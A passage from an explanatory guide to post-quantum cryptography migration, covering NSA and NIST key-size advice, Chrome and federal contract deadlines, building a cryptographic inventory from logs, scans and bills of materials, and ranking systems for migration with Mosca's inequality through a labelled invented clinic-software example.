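The NSA accepts that some operators cannot move their signatures to ML-DSA immediately. When these operators update their infrastructure, they may use 3,072-bit RSA or the curve P-384 as the baseline for root keys, which are at the top of a certificate chain. In a footnote, the NSA acknowledges that older equipment may need 2,048-bit RSA in some cases. Valsorda's order of preference is ML-DSA wherever possible, then RSA-3072 or P-384, and RSA-2048 only if nothing else works.

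An older NSA table, *Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite*, already set these sizes as the minimum for information classified up to top secret. The US Department of Defense had also planned to move to longer RSA keys before anyone knew of the AI findings. Under a memorandum of December 2022, it will stop issuing RSA-2048 certificates on 31 December 2027 and require at least RSA-3072, with 4,096 bits preferred.

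NIST and the NSA classify the same keys differently:

| Key | Strength against known ordinary attacks | NIST's 2024 draft | Final IR 8547, according to Ivezic and Maldonado | NSA advisory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-2048 | About 112 bits | Deprecated after 2030, disallowed after 2035 | Deprecated after 2030, disallowed after 2035 | For roots, only where older equipment needs it |
| P-256 | About 128 bits | Disallowed after 2035 | Deprecated after 2030, disallowed after 2035 | Among the algorithms to look for |
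| RSA-3072 | About 128 bits | Disallowed after 2035 | Deprecated after 2030, disallowed after 2035 | Acceptable for roots as a stopgap |
| P-384 | About 192 bits | Disallowed after 2035 | Deprecated after 2030, disallowed after 2035 | Acceptable for roots as a stopgap |

NIST rates P-256 and RSA-3072 as equally strong and gives them the same dates, but of the two, the NSA accepts only RSA-3072. A civilian agency can keep P-256 until the end of 2030 without using a deprecated algorithm, while a military operator should be replacing it now.

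The two agencies' advice is compatible as long as the stopgap is temporary, but it may not be, because roots often stay in use for ten or twenty years. An RSA-3072 root created in 2027 with a twenty-year life would expire in 2047, more than a decade after NIST disallows it. An organization that needs such a root should give it an expiry date no later than the end of 2030, or at least set a date for withdrawing it.

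Hurst points out that an attacker who can forge certificates under an old root can deceive every device that still trusts it, even if the device already trusts the replacement. Creating a new root therefore protects an organization only once the old root has been removed from every device, so the plan needs a date for that removal as well as one for the new key.

This kind of stopgap is less necessary for key establishment, because ML-KEM is already widely available in hybrid form. The NSA accepts a hybrid key exchange where an operator needs one, which Valsorda describes as a reversal of the NSA's previous recommendations.

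### Private organizations and their suppliers

Most private organizations take their practical deadlines from suppliers and contracts. The closest is 15 March 2027, the date Google has set in Chrome for certificates that depend on a P-256 authority. Google also asks website operators to replace P-256 keys on their own servers and to adopt a hybrid of ML-KEM and an elliptic curve, but gives no deadline for either. Sites can adopt the hybrid now. Post-quantum signatures for websites will take longer because they depend on Merkle tree certificates, a new format that Chrome plans to support very early in 2027. Certification authorities have to offer these certificates before sites can install them.

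Google's target for its own encryption is 2029, according to Otto. A supplier's target covers only the supplier's part of the connection. For example, Cloudflare's network often sits between a visitor and a company's own server, with one connection to each. The company has to upgrade its server before the connection between Cloudflare and that server can use the new algorithms.

Amazon, which owns the cloud provider AWS, signed the industry statement of 2 December. Tsai quotes a report that the signatories urged adoption "as soon as possible". That phrase sets no date, so an AWS customer should look for one for each service it uses. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, was not among the eight signatories. Chrome's timetable does not apply to Firefox, so a company that relies on Firefox should find out which version will support the digital signatures it intends to use.

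Companies with operations abroad may have other dates to meet. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre wants organizations with high-value data, critical systems or complex dependencies to finish their most important migration work by 1 January 2031, Hurst reports. It set that timetable in 2025. NIST's FAQ has an entry on timelines by country and region.

In the United States, government contracts are the most likely source of a binding date. The White House ordered the council that writes the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's purchasing rules, to propose an amendment by 19 December 2026. The amendment would require "covered contractors" to comply with NIST's FIPS, including all applicable post-quantum standards, by 31 December 2030. The order does not define a covered contractor, and a proposed rule is not binding until the council makes it final.

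Taken literally, this would give contractors less time than the agencies they serve. FIPS 204 and 205 are signature standards, and agencies have until the end of 2031 to move the signatures on their most important systems, while a contractor might have to finish a year earlier. The council could avoid this by how it defines "applicable", so companies that sell to the government have good reason to comment on the proposal.

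The law firm Skadden (2026) advises contractors, subcontractors, operators of critical infrastructure, and providers of software and cloud services to start preparing. It suggests that they consider which of their data will stay sensitive for a long time, what their vendors have planned, and whether they are ready to supply a cryptographic bill of materials. The White House ordered federal agencies to help owners and operators of critical infrastructure develop migration plans, but set no date by which those owners and operators must finish migrating.

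### What the December call changed

The December announcements did not change any binding US deadline. The White House dates are still those from June, NIST's are still those from October, and the requirement for new national security systems was already due to begin in January. Dalton, Hurst and Valsorda examined the NSA's advisory in detail, and none reported a new deadline in it. The British authorities also referred organizations to their existing timetable. Chrome's March 2027 date is new, and a website that ignores it will lose visitors, but it is a company's decision about its own browser.

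NIST's request to accelerate mainly affects how organizations use the time they have. An agency that had planned to begin its priority migrations in 2029 would still meet the official deadline, but it would be ignoring the request and taking a chance on the revised timeline. It would also be assuming that RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography will stay safe until then, which the disclosures have made less certain.

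### A contractor with three sets of dates

The manufacturer described earlier, which sells radios to the army, runs a service for a civilian agency and has an online shop, would have to follow several calendars at once. Suppose that the radios are part of a national security system and use certificates issued by the Defense Department. Suppose also that the agency has designated the service a high value asset, and that the shop's certificate depends on an authority with a P-256 key. The company's dates would then be these:

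| Date | Part of the business | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | New radios | They can support the CNSA 2.0 algorithms |
| 15 March 2027 | Online shop | Its certificate no longer depends on a P-256 authority |
| 31 December 2027 | Radio certificates | DoD stops issuing them with RSA-2048 |
| 2 January 2030 | Agency service | It supports TLS 1.3 |
| 2030 | Older radios | The army phases out those that cannot support the new algorithms |
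| 31 December 2030 | Agency service | It uses post-quantum key establishment |
| 31 December 2031 | Agency service | It uses post-quantum signatures |

The radios have the first deadline. If the next model cannot run ML-KEM-1024 and ML-DSA-87, the company needs to tell the army now and agree on an upgrade or another product. The online shop has the next deadline, although no government rule applies to it. Replacing its certificate is probably the easiest job on the list.

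The agency must meet the deadlines for its service and will pass them on through the contract. Its migration plan was due in October, so the company can ask whether the service is in the plan and for which year. If the agency has not made the service a priority, the company might have until 2035, unless the new purchasing rule sets a deadline of the end of 2030. The rule could also make the signature deadline a year earlier, so the company would be wise to price both dates into its next bid.

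One engineering team may build the cryptography for all three parts of the business. It could use the NSA's larger algorithms for both the radios and the agency service, because NIST approves them too. The shop would also have to offer the hybrid that Google recommends, which contains the smaller ML-KEM-768.

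## Making an inventory of the cryptography in use

The manufacturer's calendar is useful only if the company knows which algorithms its radios, agency service and shop use. Many organizations don't know this. In November 2022, OMB ordered civilian agencies to list their quantum-vulnerable cryptography. In May 2026, many agencies still could not say with confidence what cryptography protected their systems, according to experts quoted in FedTech's *Agencies Question Security Protocols Amid Shift to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026).

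### Why the inventory comes before the ranking

NIST puts the inventory before risk assessment because an organization cannot prioritize or migrate cryptography that it has not identified. Setting priorities also requires collecting facts first, such as how long a system's data must stay secret. A factsheet by CISA, the NSA and NIST, available as the American Hospital Association's *Quantum-Readiness* (2023), adds that an inventory can help identify which data sets are at higher risk because outsiders can reach them.

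The company Meta reversed the order in its own migration, defining its criteria for high, medium and low priority before building the inventory (Meta, 2026). The two approaches are compatible, because Meta could apply its criteria only to systems it had found. Settling the criteria early means that the people filling in the inventory know which facts to ask for and don't have to go back to every system owner later.

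Bill Newhouse, who leads NIST's migration project, told the FedTech panel that agencies had to take their existing lists of high value assets and record the cryptography each asset uses in a spreadsheet. A private company could start the same way, with the systems it already considers critical.

### What to record

NIST suggests eleven kinds of information for the inventory:

| Field | Example | Use in the migration |
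|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | RSA, AES, ML-KEM | Separates what has to change from what can stay |
| Protocols and services | TLS, SSH, a VPN, code signing | Shows whether an algorithm establishes keys or signs data |
| Keys | Type, owner, application, expiry date, status | Gives a person to ask and a date for replacement |
| Certificates and their chains | A website's certificate and the authorities above it | Can reveal a P-256 key higher in the chain |
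| Dependent systems | A payroll application | Shows what could stop working after a change |
| Protected data | Medical files that must stay secret for 20 years | Shows the exposure to "harvest now, decrypt later" |
| Libraries and versions | OpenSSL 3.0 and its validation status | Shows whether a software update could add the new algorithms |
| Parameters | A 2,048-bit key, the curve P-256 | Determines which of the official dates apply |
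| Hardware that holds keys | A hardware security module, a smart card | May need new firmware or replacement |
| Hosting and vendor boundaries | A cloud key service, online payroll software | Shows who has to make the change |
| Ease of replacement | Fixed in the code or set in a file; room for larger keys | Helps to estimate the work |

The inventory describes keys but must never contain them. Anyone who found a private key in it could decrypt data or forge signatures. Even without the keys, the list would help an attacker choose a target. *Cryptographic Inventory* (Molchanovsky, Montblanch et al., 2025), a white paper by staff of the bank HSBC and several technology companies, therefore advises organizations to protect the inventory as highly sensitive information.

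Software can fill in only some of these fields. CISA's *Strategy for Migrating to Automated Post-Quantum Cryptography Discovery and Inventory Tools* (August 2024) examined the nine items that OMB had asked agencies to report on each system. Tools could help collect three: the algorithm with its purpose and key length, the software package and its maker, and the operating system. Staff had to enter the rest by hand, including who hosted the system and how long its data needed protection. Scanners may have improved since then, but somebody who understands the data still has to specify how long it must stay secret, which for a medical file depends on the law and on patients' needs.

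Staff will also find algorithms they don't recognize. OMB encourages agencies to treat any public-key algorithm as quantum-vulnerable unless they know definitively that it is resistant. This may add a few items to the list needlessly, but wrongly assuming an algorithm is resistant could leave a vulnerable system out of the plan.

### What logs reveal

NIST describes five sources of logs that can supply parts of an inventory. An organization may already be collecting these logs in one place.

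Cloud providers log calls to their key management services. Each entry identifies the key, its type (such as RSA_2048 or ECC_NIST_P256) and the application that used it. The logs also show how often applications use each key, which helps separate active keys from abandoned ones. Keys that an application stores in its own files don't appear in these logs.

Network devices and proxies, the servers that relay web traffic, can log the algorithms agreed for each connection. One of NIST's examples is ECDHE-RSA-AES128-GCM-SHA256. ECDHE means the two sides established a key with elliptic curves, and RSA means the server signed with an RSA key, so both need replacing. AES128-GCM is the cipher and SHA256 is a hash function, and both stay in place after the migration.

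In TLS 1.3, the cipher suite name covers only the cipher and the hash, so an administrator who wants to know whether a connection used ML-KEM has to log the key-establishment group as well. TLS 1.3 also encrypts the server's certificate, so a passive network sensor cannot read it.

Operating systems can record which programs load a cryptographic library or read a private key file. These records help find forgotten applications, but knowing that a program loaded a library isn't enough to tell which of its algorithms the program uses. Linux records access to key files only after an administrator sets up rules to watch them.

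Identity providers, which let staff sign in to many applications with one account, log how they sign login tokens. The label RS256 means an RSA signature and ES256 means a P-256 signature, both of which are quantum-vulnerable. NIST also suggests checking Windows login tickets for the old cipher RC4. This check is worth doing for general security but contributes little to a post-quantum migration, because RC4 is a symmetric cipher.

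An organization's own certificate authority logs every certificate request, with the key length and signature algorithm, but has no record of certificates that a department bought elsewhere. The free search site crt.sh can help find those issued for the organization's public domains.

All five sources cover only the period when someone was collecting logs. A month of records will miss a program that runs once a year or a backup connection that carries traffic only in an emergency.

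Meta went further and built logging into a cryptographic library that most of its core infrastructure services use. According to Meta (2024), the library counts identical operations and periodically records the totals, which avoids logging each operation separately and leaving the gaps that sampling would. Engineers can then find every service that calls a weak algorithm through the library. Some applications at Meta use other cryptographic tools and need separate monitoring. Few organizations could fully copy this approach, because most of their software comes from suppliers and does not share one library.

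### What scans reveal

A network scan connects to a server and tests which algorithms it will accept, while a log shows which ones the server and its visitors agreed to use. A scan may find that a server supports a hybrid of ML-KEM and an elliptic curve, while the log shows that many visitors with old software still connect with the curve alone. A scan may also find an obsolete option that, according to the log, nobody has used for a year, and the administrator can probably switch it off safely.

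Configuration files are an even less reliable guide to the cryptography a server uses. For *Nothing Breaks*, Han (2026) set up two websites on one nginx web server and enabled a post-quantum group for one of them. The program accepted the configuration and listed the new setting. Visitors to that site still received ordinary elliptic-curve key establishment, because the software chose the group from the default site's settings before identifying the requested site. In another test, Han configured a server for ML-KEM without a hybrid, and none of 33 simulated clients used it. An inventory compiled from the configuration files would have listed both servers as post-quantum.

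Code scans search programs for calls to cryptographic functions, and often search settings and key files too. In *Hidden Ciphers and Where to Find Them*, Näther and Hirsch (2026) built a scanner for Ruby and Go code and tested it on a benchmark with 197 known uses of cryptography. The scanner found 66 percent of them, or 84 percent excluding differences in how the scanner and the benchmark counted repeated uses.

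On the Go code alone, Näther and Hirsch's scanner found 89 percent of the uses of cryptography, and CBOMkit, an existing open-source tool, found 54 percent. CBOMkit's result rose to 65 percent on the libraries it is designed to cover. Näther and Hirsch also created the benchmark, which may favour their scanner, but both tools missed real uses. Their scanner cannot identify an algorithm that a program chooses only while it is running.

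Compiled programs are harder to search. *Static Detection of Post-Quantum Cryptographic Algorithms in Stripped Binaries* (2026) starts from the finding that searches for cryptography fail when developers build a library directly into a program, remove the names of its functions, or write their own version of an algorithm. Much commercial software arrives in this form, so the buyer has to ask the supplier which cryptography it uses.

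NIST lists several open-source tools, including pqcscan and sslscan, which test servers, and a plugin for the code checker SonarQube that finds cryptography in source code. The PQC Coalition offers a free workbook for storing the inventory. NIST also suggests asking the suppliers of existing monitoring tools whether their tools can collect the same information, which could save a small organization from buying anything new.

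### The cryptography bill of materials

A cryptography bill of materials (CBOM) lists the algorithms, libraries and protocols in a system or application. A supplier can provide one for a product, and a code scanner can generate one for software that an organization writes itself. Most of the tools use a common format called CycloneDX, so an organization can combine lists from different sources.

Molchanovsky and colleagues caution that a CBOM describes what a product can do but not how a customer has configured it. A VPN product's CBOM might list both RSA-2048 and ML-KEM without showing which one the customer uses. Han found the same limitation with two nginx configurations that differed by one word in the key-establishment setting. They gave visitors different protection, but their CBOMs were identical.

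A CBOM may also omit the reason for a cryptographic choice. *Architecture-Derived CBOMs for Cryptographic Migration* (2026) notes that current approaches record cryptography largely apart from the system's design and the decisions behind it. The person planning a migration needs to know, for example, if an engineer kept RSA-2048 because an important customer's equipment accepts nothing else.

OMB's memorandum uses the term "cryptography bill of materials" (CBOM) more broadly. Agencies are to feed results from code analysis and network scanners into a central CBOM that gives a current view of the whole agency. A supplier asked for "a CBOM" should therefore check whether the customer wants a list for one product or details of how a service is running.

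### An invented example

The company in this example is invented, along with its log entries and scan results. It has 30 employees, sells appointment software to clinics, and keeps backups of their patient records. Its inventory has four rows:

| System | Algorithms and parameters | Keys and certificates | Software, hardware and supplier | Data and how long it must stay secret | Ease of replacement |
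|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public website | TLS 1.2 and 1.3; X25519 or P-256 for key establishment; P-256 signatures | Certificate from a P-256 authority, expires 9 February 2027; owner: IT manager | nginx with OpenSSL 3.0 on a rented server | Enquiry forms, 2 years | Fairly easy: newer OpenSSL, a changed setting and a new certificate |
| Staff VPN | P-256 for key establishment; RSA-2048 certificates; AES-256 | One certificate per laptop from the company's own authority, renewed yearly; owner: IT manager | A supplier's VPN appliance | Patient records, 25 years | Depends on new firmware from the supplier |
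| Code-signing key | RSA-3072 with SHA-256 | No expiry date; owner: release manager | A USB hardware token; an update program written in Go | Nothing secret, but installed copies rely on the signatures for up to 10 years | Hard: every installed copy contains the matching public key |
| Archived backups | AES-256 for the files; RSA-2048 to encrypt the AES keys | Key named "backup-wrap", active; owner: unknown | A cloud provider's key service | Patient records, 25 years | Uncertain: the provider must offer a replacement, and the company must re-encrypt the old AES keys |

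The IT manager found the cryptography through these entries and results:

| System | Log entry or scan result | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Public website | Proxy log: `TLSv1.2 ECDHE-ECDSA-AES128-GCM-SHA256`. Server scan: X25519 and P-256 accepted, no ML-KEM | Elliptic curves both establish the keys and sign |
| Staff VPN | VPN log: `AES_CBC_256/HMAC_SHA2_256_128/PRF_HMAC_SHA2_256/ECP_256`. Certificate authority log: event 4887, RSA, 2,048 bits | ECP_256 is another name for P-256; the laptops have RSA certificates |
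| Code-signing key | Code scan: call to `rsa.VerifyPKCS1v15` in `updater/verify.go` | The update program checks RSA signatures |
| Archived backups | Cloud key log: `Encrypt backup-wrap RSA_2048`, every Sunday | An RSA key protects the AES keys |

The AES key for each backup archive is encrypted with RSA, so someone who copied an archive and its encrypted key could break the RSA key later and read patient records that the company had promised to keep secret for 25 years. The inventory would have missed this risk if the manager had written only "AES-256". The website's certificate expires five weeks before Chrome stops trusting P-256 authorities, so the company can solve that problem at the ordinary renewal.

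The manager still had to talk to people. The code scan found the signature check but not the USB token, which the release manager keeps in a drawer. The 25-year period came from a contract with the clinics. A long-serving employee then remembered older backup tapes, kept in a safe and encrypted with a key on a memory stick. No log or scan could have revealed the tapes, which need a fifth row in the inventory. Molchanovsky and colleagues list offline keys like this one among the things automated tools miss.

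### How inventories fail

Embedded devices are easy to miss because an organization often cannot install scanning software on them. A door controller or medical scanner may appear in the network equipment list or purchasing records but not in the cryptographic inventory, so comparing these records with the inventory will show which devices are missing. CISA warned that tools might not detect cryptography embedded in software packages or customized applications, and advised agencies to ask vendors about it and track those products by hand.

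Inventory entries for a supplier's online service most often go wrong by listing only the connection. A scan can test the link between a company and its payroll provider, but it cannot show how the provider encrypts the stored salaries or sends them to a bank. If the supplier says only that it uses "industry-standard encryption", the algorithm field should say "unknown" so that somebody knows to follow up, since a blank field looks like unfinished paperwork.

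Administrators often discover a hard-coded algorithm when they change a setting and the logs still show the old algorithm. In other cases, a connection to a partner fails as soon as someone switches the old algorithm off. A trial on a test system can expose both problems before they affect customers. By contrast, Han describes a widely used tool for configuring SSH servers that selects its algorithms according to the software version on each machine. Its files contain three possible lists, and an administrator can tell which one applies only by checking the machine itself.

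Meta asks its developers to report cryptography that its monitoring misses, including what they plan to use in new systems. Microsoft researchers recommend threat modeling, a structured review of how someone might attack a system, to uncover hidden dependencies, according to Campus Technology's *Organizations Advised to Expand Threat Modeling in Preparation for Quantum-Era Attacks* (2026).

Even a complete inventory goes out of date. Stephen Hunt, a chief technology officer at the software company HCLSoftware, told the FedTech panel that an inventory can be accurate on the day of delivery and "stale the next week". Signs of this include expired certificates still on the list and new keys that appear in the logs but not on the list. Hunt recommends automated discovery, ideally every day. Microsoft's *Building your cryptographic inventory* also recommends continuous monitoring of code, storage,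 network traffic and running programs rather than a single scan.

HCLSoftware and Microsoft have a commercial reason to prefer continuous scanning, since both sell security software, but inventories do go out of date. Stefan Kölbl, a security engineer at Google, proposes making the inventory part of ordinary key management. A small company could update a row whenever it renews a certificate, buys a product or releases software, and record the date and method of the last check. That would cost much less than a daily scan and would catch most planned changes, though the company would still need to scan occasionally to find unplanned ones.

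### Time, cost and completeness in practice

The scan itself can be quick. Näther and Hirsch ran their scanner on ten services that they operated themselves, including GitLab, which developers use to store code, and the database PostgreSQL. It processed 57,610 files in under six minutes and found 370 items, of which 52 were candidates for post-quantum migration. The researchers then reviewed all 370 by hand and found no false detections, but 43 came from test files and not from cryptography that protected anything. The six minutes exclude this review and the manual inspection beforehand.

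The scanner found everything on the list from that manual inspection. Näther and Hirsch do not call the result complete, because the list was partial. Any claim that a tool has found 95 percent of an organization's cryptography has the same problem, because nobody knows the true total. A buyer can test such a claim by running the tool on a few systems whose cryptography the staff already know well.

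Molchanovsky and colleagues think that a full inventory of a large organization is likely to take several years and substantial investment, but they give no figure for the cost. They suggest budgeting for discovery first, and for repairs once the organization knows what it has found. Federal agencies received no new money for their inventories, according to Newhouse.

Public evidence of the agencies' progress is mixed. In *Are federal agencies' post-quantum cryptography preparations on track?*, FedScoop reported that the departments of Agriculture and Education could not share an update on their required inventories, and that Transportation and the Treasury did not respond. This does not prove that the inventories were missing, since agencies may have good security reasons for saying little. OMB wrote in June 2026 that agencies had already used their inventories to identify old systems that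 would be too difficult or costly to migrate. That is useful progress, but agencies could have done this without finding all their other systems.

OMB's schedule lets agencies begin their first pilots in 2027, while the inventory phase is still under way. A private organization can likewise upgrade a website it understands while still asking suppliers about its other systems.

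## Deciding which systems to move first

The appointment-software company has five rows in its inventory, including the backup tapes, and one IT manager, so it has to choose which to move first. NIST says little about that choice in its own words. In its statement of 3 December, NIST asked organizations to put "high-risk and critical" systems first but did not define the term. In the FAQ entry on where to start, NIST links to six methods from other bodies.

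Coker reports that the final version of IR 8547 advises federal agencies and their suppliers to begin with ML-KEM where data is particularly sensitive or must stay secret for a long time. OMB's memorandum of June 2026 is the best official source of criteria to apply to a list of systems.

### OMB's criteria for a priority system

OMB requires civilian agencies to prioritize the first three kinds of system in this table, and adds that they should include the last two:

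| Criterion | Meaning | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| High impact system | Losing its confidentiality, integrity or availability could do severe or catastrophic harm | A system that dispatches emergency crews |
| High Value Asset | The government or its adversaries value it highly, the agency cannot perform its essential functions without it, or it helps to keep the rest of the civilian government secure | A database of background checks on federal employees |
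| Other sensitive or vulnerable system | The agency decides, and OMB encourages it to consult CISA | A store of confidential business filings |
| Access control built on vulnerable algorithms | It uses RSA or elliptic-curve keys to decide who may log in | Smart-card login for staff |
| Data still sensitive in 2030 | Its disclosure would still damage the agency's work in that year | Security plans for a dam |

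The definition of a high impact system comes from FIPS 199, a NIST standard under which agencies rate confidentiality, integrity and availability separately. A system is high impact if any of the three is rated "high". The definition of a High Value Asset comes from a 2018 OMB memorandum, M-19-03, which lets an agency designate a system on any of the three grounds in the table.

Both labels measure how much harm a failure would do, whatever caused it. The dispatch system may qualify only because it must never stop. Most of its messages are worthless to an eavesdropper a day later, so an attacker would gain very little by recording its traffic, but might be able to shut it down by forging an administrator's login. An agency therefore needs to know why a system is on the list before deciding which part of the system's cryptography to replace first.

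Login systems are on the list for a similar reason. They may hold few secrets, but anyone who can impersonate an administrator can reach whatever the administrator can. Many depend on signatures, which OMB schedules for a year after key establishment, so an agency that followed the phases literally would finish protecting its logins last among its priorities. That is acceptable only if nobody can forge the old signatures before then.

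A file created in December 2026 has to stay sensitive for only four years to meet the 2030 criterion, and most personnel records and many contracts would. An agency could easily end up with most of its systems on an unranked priority list. A private organization can still borrow OMB's approach by asking which failures would hurt it most, but it should record the actual date until which each kind of data must stay secret, not just whether that date falls after 2030.

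### Why key establishment usually comes first

In the 2024 draft of IR 8547, Moody and colleagues discussed four uses of cryptography: network protocols, email and documents, user and machine authentication, and code signing. They kept the same four headings in the final report. The uses differ mainly in what attackers can do before they can break the old algorithms.

Network protocols such as TLS are urgent because attackers can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it once they have a quantum computer, an attack known as "harvest now, decrypt later". Modern protocols create a fresh key for each connection, so someone who steals a server's long-term key cannot decrypt earlier connections. Cryptographers call this property forward secrecy. An attacker with a quantum computer could still decrypt recorded traffic, but would have to break a separate key for each connection. This protects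 unimportant traffic for as long as breaking each key takes substantial resources.

Moody and colleagues wrote in the draft that NIST expected to put key establishment first when it revised its guidance for particular applications, especially TLS and IKE, the protocol many VPNs use to agree on keys. These protocols use a separate key to prove identity, so an organization can replace key establishment this year and signatures later.

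Encrypted email can be recorded in the same way, and breaking one key can reveal much more. Under S/MIME, a widely used standard, the sender typically protects each message with the recipient's long-term public key. An attacker who breaks that key can read every recorded message it protected, perhaps several years of correspondence.

Signed documents are less urgent, but some will still be needed after their signature algorithm is no longer secure. A contract signed in 2026 may be needed as evidence in court in 2045, when a forger might be able to produce a different contract with an equally valid signature and a false date. Owners can add a post-quantum signature or timestamp to old documents later, as long as they do so before anyone can forge the original type of signature.

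Authentication only has to be secure at the moment someone logs in. The draft therefore allowed organizations to keep using quantum-vulnerable algorithms for logins until a quantum computer can break them, and then disable them. Relying on this would be risky, because the first owner of such a computer may not announce it and replacing the algorithms takes time. The user's side, the server's side and the certificate authority all have to support the new algorithm, and some organizations will also have to issue new smart cards.

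Code signing usually has the same time limit, except on devices that cannot change how they check a signature. Some manufacturers place the checking program and its public key in read-only memory so that malware cannot alter them. If someone later breaks that key, the manufacturer cannot repair the device remotely, because the device will accept forged updates as readily as genuine ones. In the draft, Moody and colleagues advised manufacturers to make such devices require quantum-resistant signatures from the start if the devices might still be in use when a cryptographically relevant quantum computer exists.

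A manufacturer that sells a scanner in 2027 and expects hospitals to use it until 2042 has to make this decision now. Each month it delays, it sells more scanners that it may later have to replace by hand. For products like these, signatures deserve the same priority as key establishment. *The NSA Urges Faster PQC Migration* (Ishikiriyama, 2026) also lists firmware signing and hardware roots of trust, the built-in components where a device's security checks begin, among the NSA's top priorities. Ishikiriyama's employer, wolfSSL, sells software for this purpose, but NIST's reasoning leads to the same conclusion.

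An organization may be unable to move its most urgent system first. An application cannot use post-quantum certificates until its protocol, software library, certificate authority and any hardware that holds its keys all support them. An internal certificate authority may store nothing that needs to stay secret for long, but several more important systems may be unable to finish moving until it has moved.

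### Mosca's inequality

To decide whether a system is late, Moody and colleagues used a rule named after the mathematician Michele Mosca. Let *X* be the number of years the data must stay secret, *Y* the number of years the migration will take, and *Z* the number of years until someone can break the old cryptography. The organization is already late if

*X* + *Y* > *Z*

Suppose a clinic's records must stay secret for 25 years, the migration takes two years from the end of 2026, and the old algorithm stays secure for another 15. The clinic sends its last record under the old algorithm at the end of 2028, so that record must stay secret until the end of 2053. An attacker who stored the encrypted record can read it from the end of 2041, 12 years before the secrecy period ends. The inequality gives the same gap, since 25 + 2 is 12 more than 15.

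Rearranging the rule gives a deadline of *Z* − *X* years for finishing the migration safely. If data needs two years of secrecy and the algorithm will last four, the organization has two years to migrate. If *X* is larger than *Z*, as it is for the clinic, the deadline has already passed, and whatever an eavesdropper records today will become readable while it still needs to be secret. Migrating is still worthwhile, because each year sooner the clinic finishes protects another year's records from the attacker.

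For signatures, there may be no secret to protect, so *X* has to mean something else, such as the number of years that people or devices will keep trusting the old key after the organization switches to a new one. This can be close to zero for a website certificate. If nobody can change the key in a device, it is the working life of the last unit sold before the redesign.

*Y* is easy to underestimate. Moody and colleagues wrote that past cryptographic migrations had taken more than a decade. The Dutch research institute CWI also thinks the transition might take ten years or longer, and concludes that organizations with state or corporate secrets must already be working on it. These figures are for whole organizations and industries, whereas a single website may take a few weeks. But *Y* also includes time spent waiting for suppliers and for other jobs to finish. If one team migrates four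 systems in turn and each takes a year, *Y* for the last system is four years, so the order a team chooses affects the values of *Y* it used to choose that order.

Nobody can measure *Z*. The FAQ's range runs from 2030, through 15 to 20 years, to 30 years or more, and other published estimates from 2026 do not narrow it much:

- Coker reports a warning from Microsoft and other technology companies that a quantum computer able to break public-key cryptography could appear within five years.
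- IBM sees evidence that quantum computers could "begin approaching cryptographic relevance by the end of the decade".
- OMB wrote in June that one might appear in the coming decade.
- Meta cited experts who expected it to take 10 to 15 years.

Microsoft and IBM know the hardware well, but they also sell products for the migration, and IBM's phrase "begin approaching" is weaker than a prediction of a successful attack by 2030. An organization can plan without deciding who is right by using the earliest credible date for systems whose failure would be disastrous and a later one for systems where the damage would be tolerable.

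IBM also points out that some systems will fail earlier than others, depending on the algorithm and key size, so *Z* can vary from one row of an inventory to the next. It can also fall suddenly. According to Otto, researchers expect the attacks behind the December warning to improve.

### Four systems under different estimates

Three of the four systems in this example come from the invented company's inventory: its website, patient records archive and code-signing key. The fourth is a temperature sensor in the server room that reports to a monitoring program over TLS. The migration times are assumptions, and the example also assumes that software already installed in clinics cannot replace the public key it contains.

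| System | *X*: years the old cryptography must hold | *Y*: years to migrate | *X* + *Y* | If *Z* = 30 | If *Z* = 15 | If *Z* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website | 2, for enquiries | 0.5 | 2.5 | 27.5 to spare | 12.5 to spare | 1.5 to spare |
| Health archive | 25, for patient records | 2 | 27 | 3 to spare | 12 late | 23 late |
| Code-signing root | 10, while installed copies trust it | 2 | 12 | 18 to spare | 3 to spare | 8 late |
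| Temperature sensor | 0, since old readings are worthless | 5, at its normal replacement | 5 | 25 to spare | 10 to spare | 1 late |

The systems rank in the same order in every column because Mosca's inequality subtracts the same *Z* from each sum. As *Z* falls, more systems become late, and the company then has to compare the harm each could cause.

If the old algorithms last 30 years, no system is late. The company must still start on the archive within three years, but it could change the other systems when they are due for renewal. If the algorithms last 15 years, the archive is late and comes first, followed by the code-signing root, which has three years to spare. The archive would still be seven years late if the algorithms lasted to the upper end of the FAQ's middle range.

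If the algorithms fail at the end of 2030, the archive and the code-signing root are both late. The archive is later by 15 years, but the company should start both jobs at once, because a forged update could install spying software in every clinic and expose the records that the company is trying to protect. The sensor is also late by one year, but an attacker could only read or fake the temperature of a server room. The company can leave it until last, provided that a compromised sensor does not give access to more important machines. The website is not late, but changing it takes so little work that it need not wait for the others.

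Now suppose that someone can already break both RSA and elliptic curves on ordinary computers, so *Z* is zero. Every system is late, and how long its data must stay secret is no longer a good guide to the order. The company has to ask which attack could happen tomorrow and what would stop it soonest:

1. The code-signing root moves to the top. Replacing it takes two years, so in the meantime the company should stop installed copies from accepting updates automatically and deliver them in another way, for example through staff who check each file.
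2. The website moves from near the bottom to second place. An attacker could read enquiries as they arrive or impersonate the site, and the company can fix much of this within weeks.
3. The archive drops to third, although its data is the most sensitive. An outsider would first have to obtain the files from the cloud provider or record them on the way there. The company can protect the weekly upload at once if the provider accepts ML-KEM, and then re-encrypt the AES keys for the stored files.
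4. The sensor stays last.

The order would change again if the attack worked on only one kind of algorithm. The unconfirmed reports about the AI discovery concern 256-bit elliptic curves. The company's website and staff VPN use P-256, while its code-signing key and archive use RSA. If the reports are right, the website and VPN become urgent, and the code-signing key can keep its place in the longer plan. A company whose inventory records the algorithm for each system could revise the order in an afternoon.

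Cost also affects *Z*. Cook roughly estimates that breaking one key would cost $100 million. At that price, a company with 30 employees has little to fear, but the signing key of a large software maker, trusted by hundreds of millions of computers, could be worth the money to an attacker. The small company should still prepare, because a later improvement might reduce the price.

### Full risk scoring

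An organization with hundreds of systems cannot examine each one at this length. The thorough solution is to score them all on the same questions, such as how sensitive the data is, how long it must stay secret, how easily an outsider can reach it, and how hard the cryptography will be to replace. NIST links to two general guides for organizing this work. One is *The PQC Migration Handbook* (2024), by the Dutch intelligence service AIVD and the research organizations CWI and TNO. The other is a roadmap from the Post-Quantum Cryptography Coalition, a group led by the US non-profit research organization MITRE. According to AIVD (2024), the handbook's second edition gives more concrete advice than the first on finding cryptographic assets and assessing the risk to them.

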